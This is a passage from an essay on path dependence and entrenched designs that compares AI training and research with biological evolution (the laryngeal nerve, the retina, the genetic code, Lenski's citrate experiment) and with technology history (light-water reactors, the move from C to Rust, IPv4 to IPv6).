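But a race can also encourage gambles, as March pointed out. Suppose that only the best product earns anything, that chance decides ties, and that all the rivals stick with the known design. A developer with N rivals who also sticks with it has a 1/(N + 1) chance of coming first, while the untried design offers a 20% chance. The gamble is foolish against one rival, makes no difference against four, and is the better choice against five or more, even for a single period. March found the same tendency in a more general model, where variable performance became more valuable as the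 number of competitors increased. It is hard to say which effect is stronger in frontier AI. There are only a few leading developers, and the runners-up also have paying customers. Both facts favour caution, but a developer that has fallen well behind has less to lose from an unusual design.

### Three searches

Discussions of local optima in AI often run together three different processes:

| Search | What changes | What guides it | Price of a bad step |
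|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent within one training run | The network's parameters, by small amounts | Error on the training data | A tiny fraction of a run |
| Researchers' search across designs | Architecture, data and training methods | Test scores and estimates of cost | An experiment, or at worst a full run |
| The market's selection among products | Each product's share of customers | Quality, price and familiarity | Lost revenue |

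At each step, gradient descent calculates which small change to all the parameters would reduce the error fastest, then adjusts them in that direction. It works like hill climbing, except that it moves down towards low error instead of up.

*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* uses gradient descent as a model of science as a whole, and infers that present theories are probably local optima. The metaphor is reasonable, but researchers differ from the algorithm in ways that affect whether they get stuck at a local optimum. Although nobody can calculate a gradient over possible theories or architectures, researchers can jump to a distant idea, learn from other people's failures and pursue several approaches at once.

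Success in one of these searches implies little about success in the others. Gradient descent may find excellent parameters for an architecture that is only a local optimum, meaning that researchers cannot improve it with small changes even though a very different architecture would work better. If researchers find that better architecture, customers may still never adopt it.

### Is a single training run path-dependent?

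Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, asked how much a model's final behaviour depends on the details of its training. They described plausible mechanisms for both strong and weak dependence. A feature that the network learns early may work well enough that training does not replace it with a better one, so the order of learning has a lasting effect. Alternatively, the network may reorganise itself late in training and wipe out its early structures. Something like this may happen in grokking, where a network that has only memorised its examples suddenly begins to handle new ones correctly after much further training.

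Hebbar and Hubinger did not take a side on how path-dependent training is, but they explained why it matters for safety. If training is strongly path-dependent, researchers can learn a lot about the finished model by testing it halfway through, and a correction at that stage is likely to last. But two companies using nearly the same recipe may then get models that behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

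Readers of their post offered evidence for and against path dependence. One noted that reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their random starting conditions often produce quite different results. Another cited a study of "ossification", in which earlier training makes a network less able to adapt to new data. The evidence against path dependence was that language models of many sizes develop induction heads, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, at about the same point in training. A reader also noted that path dependence is easier to prove than to rule out, because two runs that end differently are enough to demonstrate it, while ruling it out would require showing that two models behave alike on practically every input.

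Newer work has not settled the matter. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, compared grokking with ordinary steady learning on three simple tasks, including arithmetic and the recognition of handwritten digits. As its title indicates, a network can learn the same features by either route and still store them differently, which suggests that the answer depends on what one measures. The tasks are tiny, and nothing in them obviously corresponds to honesty or obedience in a frontier model. According to *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the factors other than data that determine what a network learns are still "poorly understood".

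Path dependence within a training run does not by itself cause lock-in, because a developer who dislikes the outcome can train again on different data or from a different starting point. However, later models may already have inherited the problem.

### Are dead ends rare in many dimensions?

The main objection to this picture is that it relies on intuitions from three-dimensional landscapes. A walker on a hill can move in only a few directions, whereas a neural network has billions of parameters. Gradient descent is trapped at a flat point only if the surface there curves upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance of a trap would be 1 in 1,024 with ten directions and less than 1 in 10³⁰ with a hundred. Nearly all flat points would be saddle points, where at least one direction still leads down. Dauphin, Pascanu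 and colleagues argued in 2014 that saddle points were a bigger obstacle to training large networks than poor local optima. Hebbar and Hubinger mention a similar argument, that "paths are always abundant in high-dimensional spaces".

Having many dimensions does not by itself make local optima rare. In a fully coupled NK system with 100 parts, every design can be changed in a hundred directions, yet about one design in 101 is a local optimum. The coin-toss calculation gives a different answer because it rests on different assumptions about how the directions relate to one another. Only measurement can show how common local optima are for a particular kind of design.

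*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) did this for a small part of one gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. The gene codes for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The team varied nine letters of its DNA in every possible way, giving 4⁹ = 262,144 versions. They grew the bacteria in six parallel cultures with a dose of trimethoprim too low to kill them all, and counted each version before and after. The counts gave a measure of fitness for 99.7% of the versions.

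The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as a random landscape with full coupling would have. Of these, 408 were less fit than the ordinary bacterium, and only 74 were high, meaning they had at least a hundred times the ordinary bacterium's resistance. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million walks from random starting points, moving one letter at a time. If all peaks were equally easy to reach, about 14% of the walks would have ended on a high one, but 76.5% did, after five or six steps on average. A more realistic simulation of whole populations gave 73.1%.

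High peaks were so easy to reach because uphill paths led to a typical one from 69% of the versions in the landscape, while a typical low peak was accessible from just 28 individual versions. This is partly because nearly all working versions have one of two chemically similar amino acids at a key position, and most successful walks began by acquiring one of them.

The result seems solid for this enzyme. *How far can you go?*, a 2026 review, describes another study of the same enzyme that found the highest peak accessible from most starting points. It is less clear how general the finding is. In Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* (2023), James O'Dwyer, an ecologist who was not involved, said that the highest peaks need not have attracted most of the versions. Papkou and colleagues caution that they mapped a small segment of a single gene, and that the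 choice of segment can affect the shape of the landscape.

### From bacteria to engineering

Even if AI designs form a similar landscape, searching it would be harder for a developer than for bacteria. Most versions in the well-connected part of the landscape have 27 neighbours, so an engineer who tested all of them at each step would need about 150 trials to finish a typical walk. A population of over a hundred million bacteria tests them in parallel. Small experiments and prediction both make the search easier. According to *How far can you go?*, measuring 1,400 versions is enough to get 90% of the predictive power available from measuring all the viable ones. An AI developer who extrapolates from small models to large ones hopes for a similar regularity.

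A developer can also get stuck on a slope with no dips if each step costs money. Suppose that ten successive changes would each raise profit by 1 a year, and that each costs 2 to develop and test. A developer who counts only the next year's profit makes none of them, while one who counts three years' profit makes all ten. Bacteria can accumulate gains too small for a company to pursue, so a firm that expects every release to pay for itself quickly may get stuck at many points on a landscape that bacteria climb easily.

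Engineers have some advantages over evolution. Every ancestor of a living animal had to survive and reproduce, which is one reason anatomy contains awkward leftovers, but developers can keep an unfinished design in the laboratory until it works. They can also change several parts together, as the K2 Team did with three components of the transformer. How much of an obstacle a valley is therefore depends on their budget and how long they can wait for results.

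The landscape also changes as people work on it. When chip makers and programmers adapt their products to the leading design, that design gains an advantage over its alternatives. These are the increasing returns in Arthur's model, and they can turn the leading design into a local optimum even if small changes would once have improved it.

Finally, height on the map represents only what someone has measured. In the bacterial study, a thousand walks from the same starting point ended on about 30 different high peaks on average, and which peak a walk reached was a matter of chance. All the high peaks gave strong resistance to trimethoprim, but two of the mutations found among them also protect against a chemically modified version of the drug, and another does not. Developers who optimise for the same test scores could likewise arrive at models that perform equally well on the tests but differ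 in how safely they behave elsewhere. Having many uphill paths would not help with that, because nothing in the search would favour the safer peak.

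## What evolved organisms show about entrenched designs

Developers can keep an unfinished design in the laboratory until it works, but animal populations cannot. Natural selection happens because some variants leave more surviving offspring in the present generation, so a mutation that harms its carriers becomes rarer even if it could have led to a useful trait a thousand generations later.

How strictly this holds depends on population size. *Historical Contingency and Entrenchment in Protein Evolution Under Purifying Selection* (Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin, 2014) uses a standard formula for the chance that a single new mutation eventually spreads to every member of a population. The chance is (1 − r)/(1 − r^N), where N is the number of members and r is the fitness of the existing type divided by the fitness of the mutant. In a population of 10,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1%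 spreads about once in 1,000 times, a mutation with no effect once in 10,000, and a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1% about once in 22 million. In a population of 100, the harmful mutation is almost as likely to spread as one with no effect, because luck outweighs such a small difference in fitness. Small populations can therefore drift to lower fitness. A large population occasionally passes through a less fit state too, when a second mutation repairs the damage before the few carriers of the first die out. But selection will not take a large population through a long decline in fitness, even if a later gain would follow.

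Biologists use the term "entrenchment" for the growing difficulty of changing a feature as later features come to depend on it. Removing a new feature may do little harm. But as other features evolve, only those that work alongside it persist. Removing the original feature later would disrupt these too, so it stays, even if an animal built without it from the start would do better.

### The recurrent laryngeal nerve

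The recurrent laryngeal nerves carry signals to most of the muscles that move the vocal cords. Each branches off the vagus nerve, which runs from the brain down the neck. The left one leaves the vagus in the chest, loops under the aorta and climbs back up to the larynx. The right one loops under an artery near the collarbone. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long, although the larynx is close to the brain.

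The usual explanation starts with fish, in which branches of the vagus nerve run to the gills, each passing behind the artery of its gill arch. Mammal embryos form a similar row of arches, and the nerve to the future larynx passes behind one of the arteries. The heart and its arteries then move down into the chest, pulling the nerve with them. An ancestor with a slightly longer neck needed only a slightly longer nerve. A direct route would have required the nerve to grow on the other side of the artery, a change that could not happen gradually.

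The recurrent laryngeal nerve's detour may do less harm than its length suggests. The nerve supplies the windpipe and gullet on its way, and long nerve cells are not unusual in large animals. In 2012 the palaeontologist Mathew Wedel estimated that the cells in this nerve were at least 28 metres long in the largest dinosaurs, which is shorter than the longest nerve cells in large whales. The route does carry some risk, because a swollen aorta or a chest tumour can press on the left nerve and paralyse a vocal cord.

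In fewer than one person in a hundred, the artery that normally holds the right nerve down develops abnormally, and the nerve runs straight to the larynx. These people generally speak normally, which suggests that the direct route works. But because the variant comes with a misplaced artery, it does not prove that a simple mutation could reroute the nerve without changing anything else. The nerve's usual route is good evidence of entrenchment, but it does little harm.

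### The retina

Light entering a human eye crosses several layers of nerve cells and fibres before reaching the receptors that detect it. The fibres run along the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot about ten times as wide as the full moon appears. In an octopus, the receptors face the incoming light and the fibres leave from behind, so there is no blind spot.

Vertebrates and octopuses both have a camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor probably had little more than light-sensitive patches. Their retinas are wired differently because they form differently in the embryo. The vertebrate retina grows out of the brain and folds in a way that leaves its receptors facing away from the light, whereas the octopus retina forms from an infolding of the skin. Once the rest of the eye had evolved around either arrangement,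 turning the retina round would have meant rebuilding most of the eye.

The vertebrate arrangement has benefits, though many writers have presented it as a plain mistake. The receptors touch a dark layer of cells that absorbs stray light, renews their light-sensitive pigment and disposes of worn-out parts. They are also close to a rich blood supply, which would block light if it lay in front of them. Ronald Kröger and Oliver Biehlmaier argued in 2009 that the layout saves space in small eyes, because the nerve cells occupy room that the eye needs anyway to bring an image into focus. Other researchers found that long cells called Müller cells guide light through the layers of guinea pig retinas like optical fibres. A 2014 study reported that these cells direct red and green light towards the receptors for daytime vision and let more of the blue reach those for night vision.

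Some of these findings show that the eye reduces a problem with its layout, not that the layout is good. A light guide through the nerve layers is useful mainly because those layers are in the way. At the point of sharpest human vision, the nerve layers are pushed aside, which suggests that they would otherwise blur the image. Nobody can compare two eyes that differ only in the direction of the retina, so it is unclear which layout is better overall. The blind spot is a definite but modest disadvantage, since each eye sees what falls in the other's blind spot.

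The two eyes also show that when lineages converge on the same general solution, one can still have a flaw that the other lacks. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, discusses a survey by the biologist Geerat Vermeij of 78 major evolutionary innovations. Vermeij found that 55 had evolved more than once, and thought that some of the other 23 might look unique only because evidence of other instances had disappeared. He concluded that historical chance plays a secondary role and determines the details. The camera eye fits that conclusion, but one of the details is a blind spot. Similarly, deep learning may have been inevitable while some of its details, including ones that matter for safety, were not.

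### The genetic code

Cells build proteins by reading genes three letters at a time. Almost all organisms use the same table to translate the 64 possible triplets into 20 amino acids and a signal to stop. In 1968 Francis Crick suggested that this table might be a "frozen accident". Its assignments could have been largely arbitrary when organisms made only a few proteins and made them imprecisely. Once organisms depended on many precisely made proteins, a change in the meaning of one triplet would have altered many of them at once, and would almost certainly have been fatal.

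Later work casts doubt on the idea that the genetic code is an accident. Triplets that differ by one letter often stand for the same amino acid or for chemically similar ones, so many copying and reading errors do little damage. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the code with a million random alternatives, giving more weight to the errors that cells make most often, and found only one that resisted errors better. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, although the pattern may partly reflect the order in which amino acids joined the code.

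A genetic code that beats all but one in a million alternatives can still be far from the best. The alternatives in that comparison came from shuffling 20 amino acids among fixed groups of triplets, which can be done in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. If one in a million of these beats the actual code, more than two trillion are better. In 2007 Artem Novozhilov, Yuri Wolf and Eugene Koonin mapped the possible codes as a landscape and placed the real one about halfway up a peak of moderate height. We would expect this if selection improved the code until too much depended on it for it to change further.

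The code is not completely frozen either. In human mitochondria, the small structures that supply cells with energy, a triplet that normally means "stop" stands for an amino acid instead. Mitochondria have their own DNA with only 13 genes for proteins, so much less depended on the old meaning. In 2019 a team in Cambridge reported a strain of *E. coli* in which it had replaced 18,214 triplets with synonyms, so that the bacterium used only 61 of the 64. The strain survived but grew more slowly. Most of the replacements bring no benefit individually, so selection could hardly have made them all for the sake of a tidier code, but the engineers could because they had the finished design in mind.

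### Measuring entrenchment in a protein

Biologists cannot rerun the history of the eye or the genetic code, but they can follow smaller histories from start to finish. Shah and colleagues did so by simulating the evolution of a bacterial protein with 238 amino acids. They set fitness to be highest at the protein's original stability and ran the simulation 100 times, letting the protein accumulate 50 changes in each run. They then moved individual changes earlier in the history or reversed them later.

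Most changes made almost no difference to fitness when they happened, and all 50 together lowered it by only about 0.05% on average. But each change's effect depended heavily on the others. In about 79% of pairs, the later change would have been worse for the protein if it had occurred when the earlier one did. In about 81% of pairs, reversing the earlier change had become more harmful by the time the later one occurred.

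The average extra penalty for a reversal was about 0.18% of fitness. In the simulated population of 10,000, that penalty makes a reversal that was harmless at first about 3.5 million times less likely to spread than a harmless change. The penalty had a modest tendency to increase as more changes accumulated, with an upward trend for 60% of the changes. Making extra stability harmless instead of harmful reduced the two main percentages to about 70% and 71%.

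The stability scores came from a computer model, but laboratory studies have found the same two effects in real proteins. *Stability-mediated epistasis constrains the evolution of an influenza protein* reports three mutations that were strongly harmful to the original protein but later spread without harm because other mutations had made the protein more stable. *Local and Global Protein Interactions Contribute to Residue Entrenchment in Beta-Lactamase TEM-1* compares two related enzymes with different amino acids at the same position. Giving either enzyme the other's amino acid badly damaged it.

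The simulation's result applies only to a protein that already works and just has to keep working. When Shah and colleagues moved the ideal stability away from its starting value, so that the protein had to improve, beneficial changes became easier to reverse as others accumulated. One likely reason is that each improvement matters less once others have brought the protein close to its target. Changes therefore do not always become harder to undo with time.

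### Replaying the citrate experiment

In 1988, Richard Lenski began an experiment that allows researchers to replay evolution with living organisms. He started twelve populations of *E. coli* that were genetically identical except for one harmless marker. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it multiplies for between six and seven generations and uses up the glucose. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples that they can revive later. The liquid contains about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule, but *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present.

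One population eventually evolved the ability to use citrate. Weak citrate users appeared shortly before generation 31,500, and after generation 33,000 stronger ones made the population several times larger. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) asked why this took so long. The necessary mutation might be extremely rare, in which case it could have occurred at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations.

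To find out, the team revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Blount reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 strains of the first 15,000 generations. Later strains produced citrate users significantly more often, though still rarely. All 19 citrate users in the replays came from strains of generation 20,000 or later. This supports the second explanation, that the population's history had made evolving citrate use more likely.

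The bacteria's earlier evolution sometimes hindered citrate use as well as preparing for it. The first step towards using citrate was a mutation that switched on a silent gene for a citrate transporter. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put an active copy of this gene into strains from different periods and competed each against an otherwise identical strain. The gene raised fitness by about 2% in the strain where the mutation had originally occurred, and perhaps by 1% in the ancestor, which is close to the smallest difference the test can detect. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains from before the innovation, and in five of those it lowered fitness by more than 20%.

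Leon and colleagues conclude that the step toward using citrate was probably slightly useful from the start, but mutations that improved growth on glucose spread faster and crowded it out. Some of the winning bacteria then carried mutations that made the step harmful. It became useful again only after further mutations, and by then progress on glucose had slowed enough for a weak citrate user to survive. Competition for quick gains on glucose delayed the much larger gain from citrate by thousands of generations.

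Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, think the long wait had more to do with how the experiment was set up than with the bacteria. They kept *E. coli* for a week or more at a time in liquid where citrate was the main or only food. They obtained 46 independent citrate users, with the first steps taking as few as 12 generations and the refinements fewer than 100. In their view, Lenski's daily transfers discarded citrate users that were slow to start growing, and a defect in his founding strain made it harder to use citrate efficiently.

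Their result shows that *E. coli* does not need tens of thousands of generations of preparation when it has to live on citrate. It does not explain why later strains succeeded more often than earlier ones in Blount's replays. Both findings can be right, because a step that is nearly inaccessible under one kind of selection can be easy under another. A developer who tests directly for a neglected property and gives slow-starting designs time to improve may likewise find alternatives that ordinary competition would eliminate.

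### Which part of the analogy survives

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that engineering and biological evolution "differ profoundly". Organisms gain new capabilities through incremental evolution, while AI developers create them through research. Animals pass on what they learn by teaching and imitation, while developers can copy a trained model outright.

The most obvious difference between engineering and evolution is foresight. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes points out that people who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics, formed hypotheses and tested them, rather than breeding thousands of random designs and keeping those that flew best. He expects the learning methods behind artificial general intelligence to be developed the same way, with automated search mostly adjusting settings within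 designs that people understand.

Engineers can also copy from unrelated designs. An AI developer can adopt a rival's published method within months, whereas no vertebrate can copy the octopus's retina. Bacteria can copy in this way to a limited extent. As Blount notes, some *E. coli* from farms and clinics use citrate because they carry small loops of DNA with a transporter gene from another species. Lenski's populations were isolated and could not acquire such a gene, so they could gain the ability only by evolving it.

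A third difference is that developers can start again. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope writes that developers train each new AI from scratch. He was discussing whether AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human capabilities did once culture let people build on what earlier generations had learned. His general rule that a lesson from evolution applies to AI only if the mechanism behind it does is useful here too.

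By that rule, much of the analogy fails. The laryngeal nerve keeps its detour because no series of small, viable steps leads to a direct route. Engineers who found a similar flaw in an AI system would not need such a series, because they could design a replacement, test it in the laboratory and switch to it in one release. The giraffe's nerve is therefore no reason to expect bad designs in AI to be permanent.

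AI development still shares with evolution the mechanism by which later parts come to depend on earlier ones. Even when developers train a new model from random parameters, they usually keep much of the training data, the software, the tests and the interfaces that connect models to tools. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code that trains a model, and training to what an animal learns in its lifetime. In that comparison, engineers replace evolution as the designer, but each version of the code still inherits most of the previous one. Pope expects most methods for making models behave as intended to still work after a change of architecture, but he also expects such a change to disrupt carefully tuned training settings and make the model harder to analyse.

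People have foresight, but they also inherit choices without reviewing them, as with the citrate in Lenski's experiment. The recipe for the liquid dates from 1950, when citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria in a particular laboratory procedure. Leon and colleagues note that about 10 units of citrate are enough to help *E. coli* absorb iron, but the recipe calls for 1,700, and new laboratories adopted it unchanged for other purposes. Any of them could have reduced the amount in an afternoon, but nobody had a reason to look at it.

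The protein simulation suggests that dependence in AI is likely to be strongest in data formats, tool interfaces and widely used software libraries. Changes became entrenched when the protein had to keep doing the same job, and these components also have to keep working while everything around them changes. A component that developers are still trying to improve, such as a training method, is more like the simulated protein that had to reach a new target. This is only an inference from one protein, and AI components may behave differently.

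Developers can deliberately undo such dependence, as the engineers who rewrote the *E. coli* genome did. We can't infer from evolution how much this would cost for an AI system, or whether a company racing its competitors would spend the money.

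## What past technologies show about early design choices

Companies and governments have had to pay for such changes in other technologies, and the records are better than those for evolution. Nuclear power stations, computer operating systems and the internet each grew around an early design that many specialists later regretted. The early reactor design is still dominant. Google is steadily moving its Android phone system away from the programming languages that once caused most of its security holes, and the internet is about halfway through switching to an address system that engineers specified in the 1990s.

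### Light-water reactors

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Most reactors contain a coolant, which carries the heat away, and a moderator, which slows the neutrons released by each split so that they split more atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water as both coolant and moderator. Early alternatives included reactors moderated by graphite and cooled by gas, reactors that used heavy water (which absorbs fewer neutrons), and reactors cooled by liquid sodium.

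*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990), the best-known account of how light-water reactors came to dominate, reports that they are considered inferior to other designs and attributes their success largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy. A submarine needs a compact reactor, and sodium coolant is dangerous at sea because it reacts violently with water. The Navy tried sodium in its second nuclear submarine and then replaced it with light water. When the US government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the Navy's team adapted its existing design, and the station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. General Electric and Westinghouse, which had both worked on naval reactors, sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices in the 1960s, taking a loss to build up the market. In terms of Arthur's model, the Navy was an early adopter with unusual preferences,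 and its choice raised the payoff of light water for electricity companies whose needs were quite different.

Light-water reactors had little competition left by the end of 1975, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Only the Canadian heavy-water design remained a potential rival. Britain and France had promoted gas-graphite reactors for 15 years, but France sold the last one, to Spain, in 1967.

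The main objection to light-water reactors is safety. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, at first about 6% of full power, and it can melt if the water stops removing that heat. Engineers knew this from the start. Alvin Weinberg, who helped invent the light-water reactor and ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lost his job in 1973 after pressing his concerns about the safety of large plants. Loss of cooling caused the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

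The light water reactor's rivals were probably no better, though. Britain ordered an advanced gas-cooled reactor at Dungeness in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. A gas-cooled plant in Colorado broke down so often that its owner closed it in 1989. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl had a graphite moderator. Someone who agrees with Cowan can reply that these designs would have improved if companies had built as many of them as light water reactors. That may be true, but nobody can check. Meanwhile, designers have reduced the light water reactor's main flaw, its reliance on powered cooling, without abandoning the design. The Westinghouse AP1000 can cool itself for three days without outside power or human action.

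Alternative reactor designs disappeared because of government decisions as well as buyers following one another. Rofer (2015), who worked in the reactor division at Los Alamos when it was suddenly dissolved, blames Milton Shaw, the official in charge of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. In the late 1960s Shaw redirected the civilian programme towards a sodium-cooled reactor that would produce more fuel than it consumed. On her account, the government gave up its other options to pursue this design as the successor to existing reactors.

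The electricity companies' choice looks like second-degree path dependence at most, because they had no good way of knowing in the 1960s whether a rival design would turn out better. Shaw's decision is a more plausible candidate for a remediable error, because a few small research programmes would have cost little compared with building power stations. But it was a remediable error only if one of those programmes would have led to a better design. Light-water designs still account for more than four in five of the world's power reactors.

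### Languages that let programs corrupt their own memory

Programmers write most operating systems in C, which dates from the early 1970s, or its descendant C++. Suppose a C program sets aside space for a name of ten characters and a user enters fourteen. Unless the programmer included a length check, the last four characters overwrite whatever is in the adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take control of the program. Another common fault is using memory after releasing it for other purposes. Security engineers call such faults memory-safety vulnerabilities.

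Safer languages existed before C. In the early 1960s Tony Hoare's team wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that checked every access to a list of values, and customers asked the team not to add an option to turn the checks off. A report for the US Air Force described the attack that such checks prevent in 1972, and the Morris worm used it to spread through thousands of computers in 1988. But the checks took processor time. Many safe languages also relied on an automatic process to clean up unused memory, which could interrupt a program at bad moments. These interruptions were acceptable in office software but much less so at the core of an operating system. By the time computers were fast enough for the slowdown from checks to matter less, companies had millions of lines of C and a workforce trained to write it.

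Rust, a programming language that had its first stable release in 2015, removed much of the trade-off between memory safety and speed. Its compiler does most of the memory checks before the program runs, so the program doesn't need a separate process to clean up memory. Google added Rust to Android as a direct alternative to C and C++.

Memory faults had been the largest source of Android vulnerabilities since the first release, according to the Android Open Source Project's documentation. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that their share fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The yearly number fell from 223 to fewer than 50, which The Hacker News (2025) also reports. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the share was below 20% for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

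Google achieved this by writing more of its new code in safe languages and making those languages work alongside C++, without rewriting most of the old code by hand or with AI. A simple example shows why that can be enough. Suppose the old code contains 100 undiscovered vulnerabilities, and people find and fix a quarter of the remaining ones each year. If programmers add 25 new ones a year, the total stays at 100. If they add none, it falls to 24 in five years, even if they change old code only to fix vulnerabilities.

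The drop in memory faults' share of vulnerabilities makes the improvement in overall security look larger than it was. Based on the published figures, vulnerabilities of all kinds fell from about 290 in 2019 to at most about 210 in 2024, so other kinds may have become more common, or people may have looked harder for them. However, the number of memory faults, which are particularly useful to attackers, fell substantially.

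Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had caught it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. A rate based on one case is very uncertain, and people have had less time to search the Rust code, but it would need to contain about 5,000 vulnerabilities to match the older code's rate.

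Development was also faster in Rust, which was a bigger surprise. Google rolled back medium and large changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and reviewed Rust changes in about 25% less time. Many of the same programmers worked in both languages, but teams were presumably free to use Rust where it suited the task, which could make the results look better than they are. Google was also reporting on its own project. If its figures are right, the safer language now saves Google money, so the company would have reason to use it even if it cared nothing about the harm to users. The savings were hard to predict because some of the benefit came only after programmers had gained experience with Rust.

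The classification depends on the date and the kind of program. For operating systems, choosing C before Rust existed was second-degree at worst, since no safe language did the job as well. But companies kept writing plenty of ordinary software that didn't need C's speed in C or C++ long after they knew the danger and had usable alternatives. Some of that was probably remediable error. The same goes for new operating-system code written in C today when the team could use Rust and has no particular reason to avoid it.

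### Internet addresses

A device needs an address to communicate over the internet. IPv4, the older of the two systems in use, stores each address in 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Its replacement, IPv6, uses 128 bits.

The network had switched to longer addresses once before. The ARPANET, from which the internet developed, began in 1969 with 8-bit addresses, enough for 256 machines, according to *IPv6*, a talk by the chief scientist of the internet registry APNIC (Huston, 2026). On 1 January 1983, its operators shut down every machine and restarted it with a new protocol that used 32-bit addresses.

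The Internet's designers had an early opportunity to choose addresses longer than 32 bits. Cerf (2019), in *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?*, recalls that around 1977 some engineers wanted 128 bits and others wanted addresses of variable length. Programmers worried that variable-length addresses would use too much processor time, and Vint Cerf, who made the decision, thought 128 bits excessive. In an earlier email, *IPv4 address size debate*, Cerf (2009) explained that he had regarded the network as an experiment and expected to design a production version if it succeeded, but "we sort of neglected that step."

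In the same discussion, Callon (2019) recalls a later, less demanding proposal, from a 1980 document, to keep IPv4 almost unchanged but give it 64-bit addresses. Each packet of data carries both the sender's and the receiver's address, so this would have added 8 bytes per packet. On the ARPANET's 50-kilobit lines, the extra bytes would have delayed each packet by slightly more than a thousandth of a second per line, and the machines would have needed some extra memory.

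By 1990 forecasters expected an important block of IPv4 addresses to run out in 1994. According to Huston's *The IPv6 transition* (APNIC, 2024), the internet's standards body had settled on the design of IPv6 by 1994, and a complete specification followed in December 1998. The designers changed little except the length of the address, so IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, and early adopters gained almost nothing. A device with only IPv6 also cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, because a 128-bit address does not fit into a 32-bit field. Every network therefore had to run both systems until all the others had adopted IPv6.

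Suppose, using invented figures, that a network operator pays 10 a year to run IPv4, 13 to run both IPv4 and IPv6, and 8 to run IPv6 alone. If every operator adds IPv6 in the same year and drops IPv4 in the next, each spends an extra 3 in the first year, then saves 2 a year, and is ahead by the third. But if the slowest operator takes twenty years to add IPv6, one that adds it at the start runs both throughout and pays 260, while one that waits until the end pays about 200. Each operator would therefore like the change to happen but prefer to go last. Android's programmers did not face this problem, because a component written in Rust is safer from the day it ships, whatever other teams do.

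A patch called network address translation also removed the urgency of replacing IPv4. It lets many devices share one public address, while a router keeps track of which data belongs to which device. A company could install it without waiting for anyone else. By 2024, about 20 billion devices were using around 3 billion IPv4 addresses.

IPv6 adoption is now substantial, but estimates vary with what is measured. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of people reaching Google over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) gives 42% of users worldwide, after weighting each country by its estimated number of internet users. The share of traffic may be much lower. *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026) reports that IPv6 carries about 10% of the traffic at a Seattle exchange where networks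 swap data. That figure probably understates IPv6 use, because large video and software companies deliver much of their data from servers inside their customers' networks, so it doesn't pass through an exchange.

In 2024 Huston extended the IPv6 adoption trend in a straight line and found it would reach 100% in late 2045, though he doubted whether completing the transition still mattered. Large services now identify themselves by name and share addresses among many sites, so companies have reorganised the internet around the shortage of IPv4 addresses. According to APNIC's 2026 article, slow adoption is not a failure, since companies that had invested in IPv4 had good reason to keep using it, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, often found it cheaper to start with IPv6. Both views are reasonable about the period after 1998, but they leave out what the patch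 made harder, such as connecting two home devices without going through a company's server.

The original choice of 32-bit internet addresses is the best example of third-degree path dependence among these cases. Engineers proposed longer addresses before the switch of 1983, though the evidence for this is participants' recollections from decades later. The added overhead was small, and the alternative was nearly the same protocol, so it would almost certainly have worked. People in 1980 could hardly have imagined billions of phones on the network, but they could have chosen 64 bits because the experiment might become permanent and their expectations for it might be wrong.

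### The case for a fixed course

All of this assumes that technology could have developed differently. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, largely deny this. They argue that present choices will barely change which technologies people invent, in what order, or what form they take.

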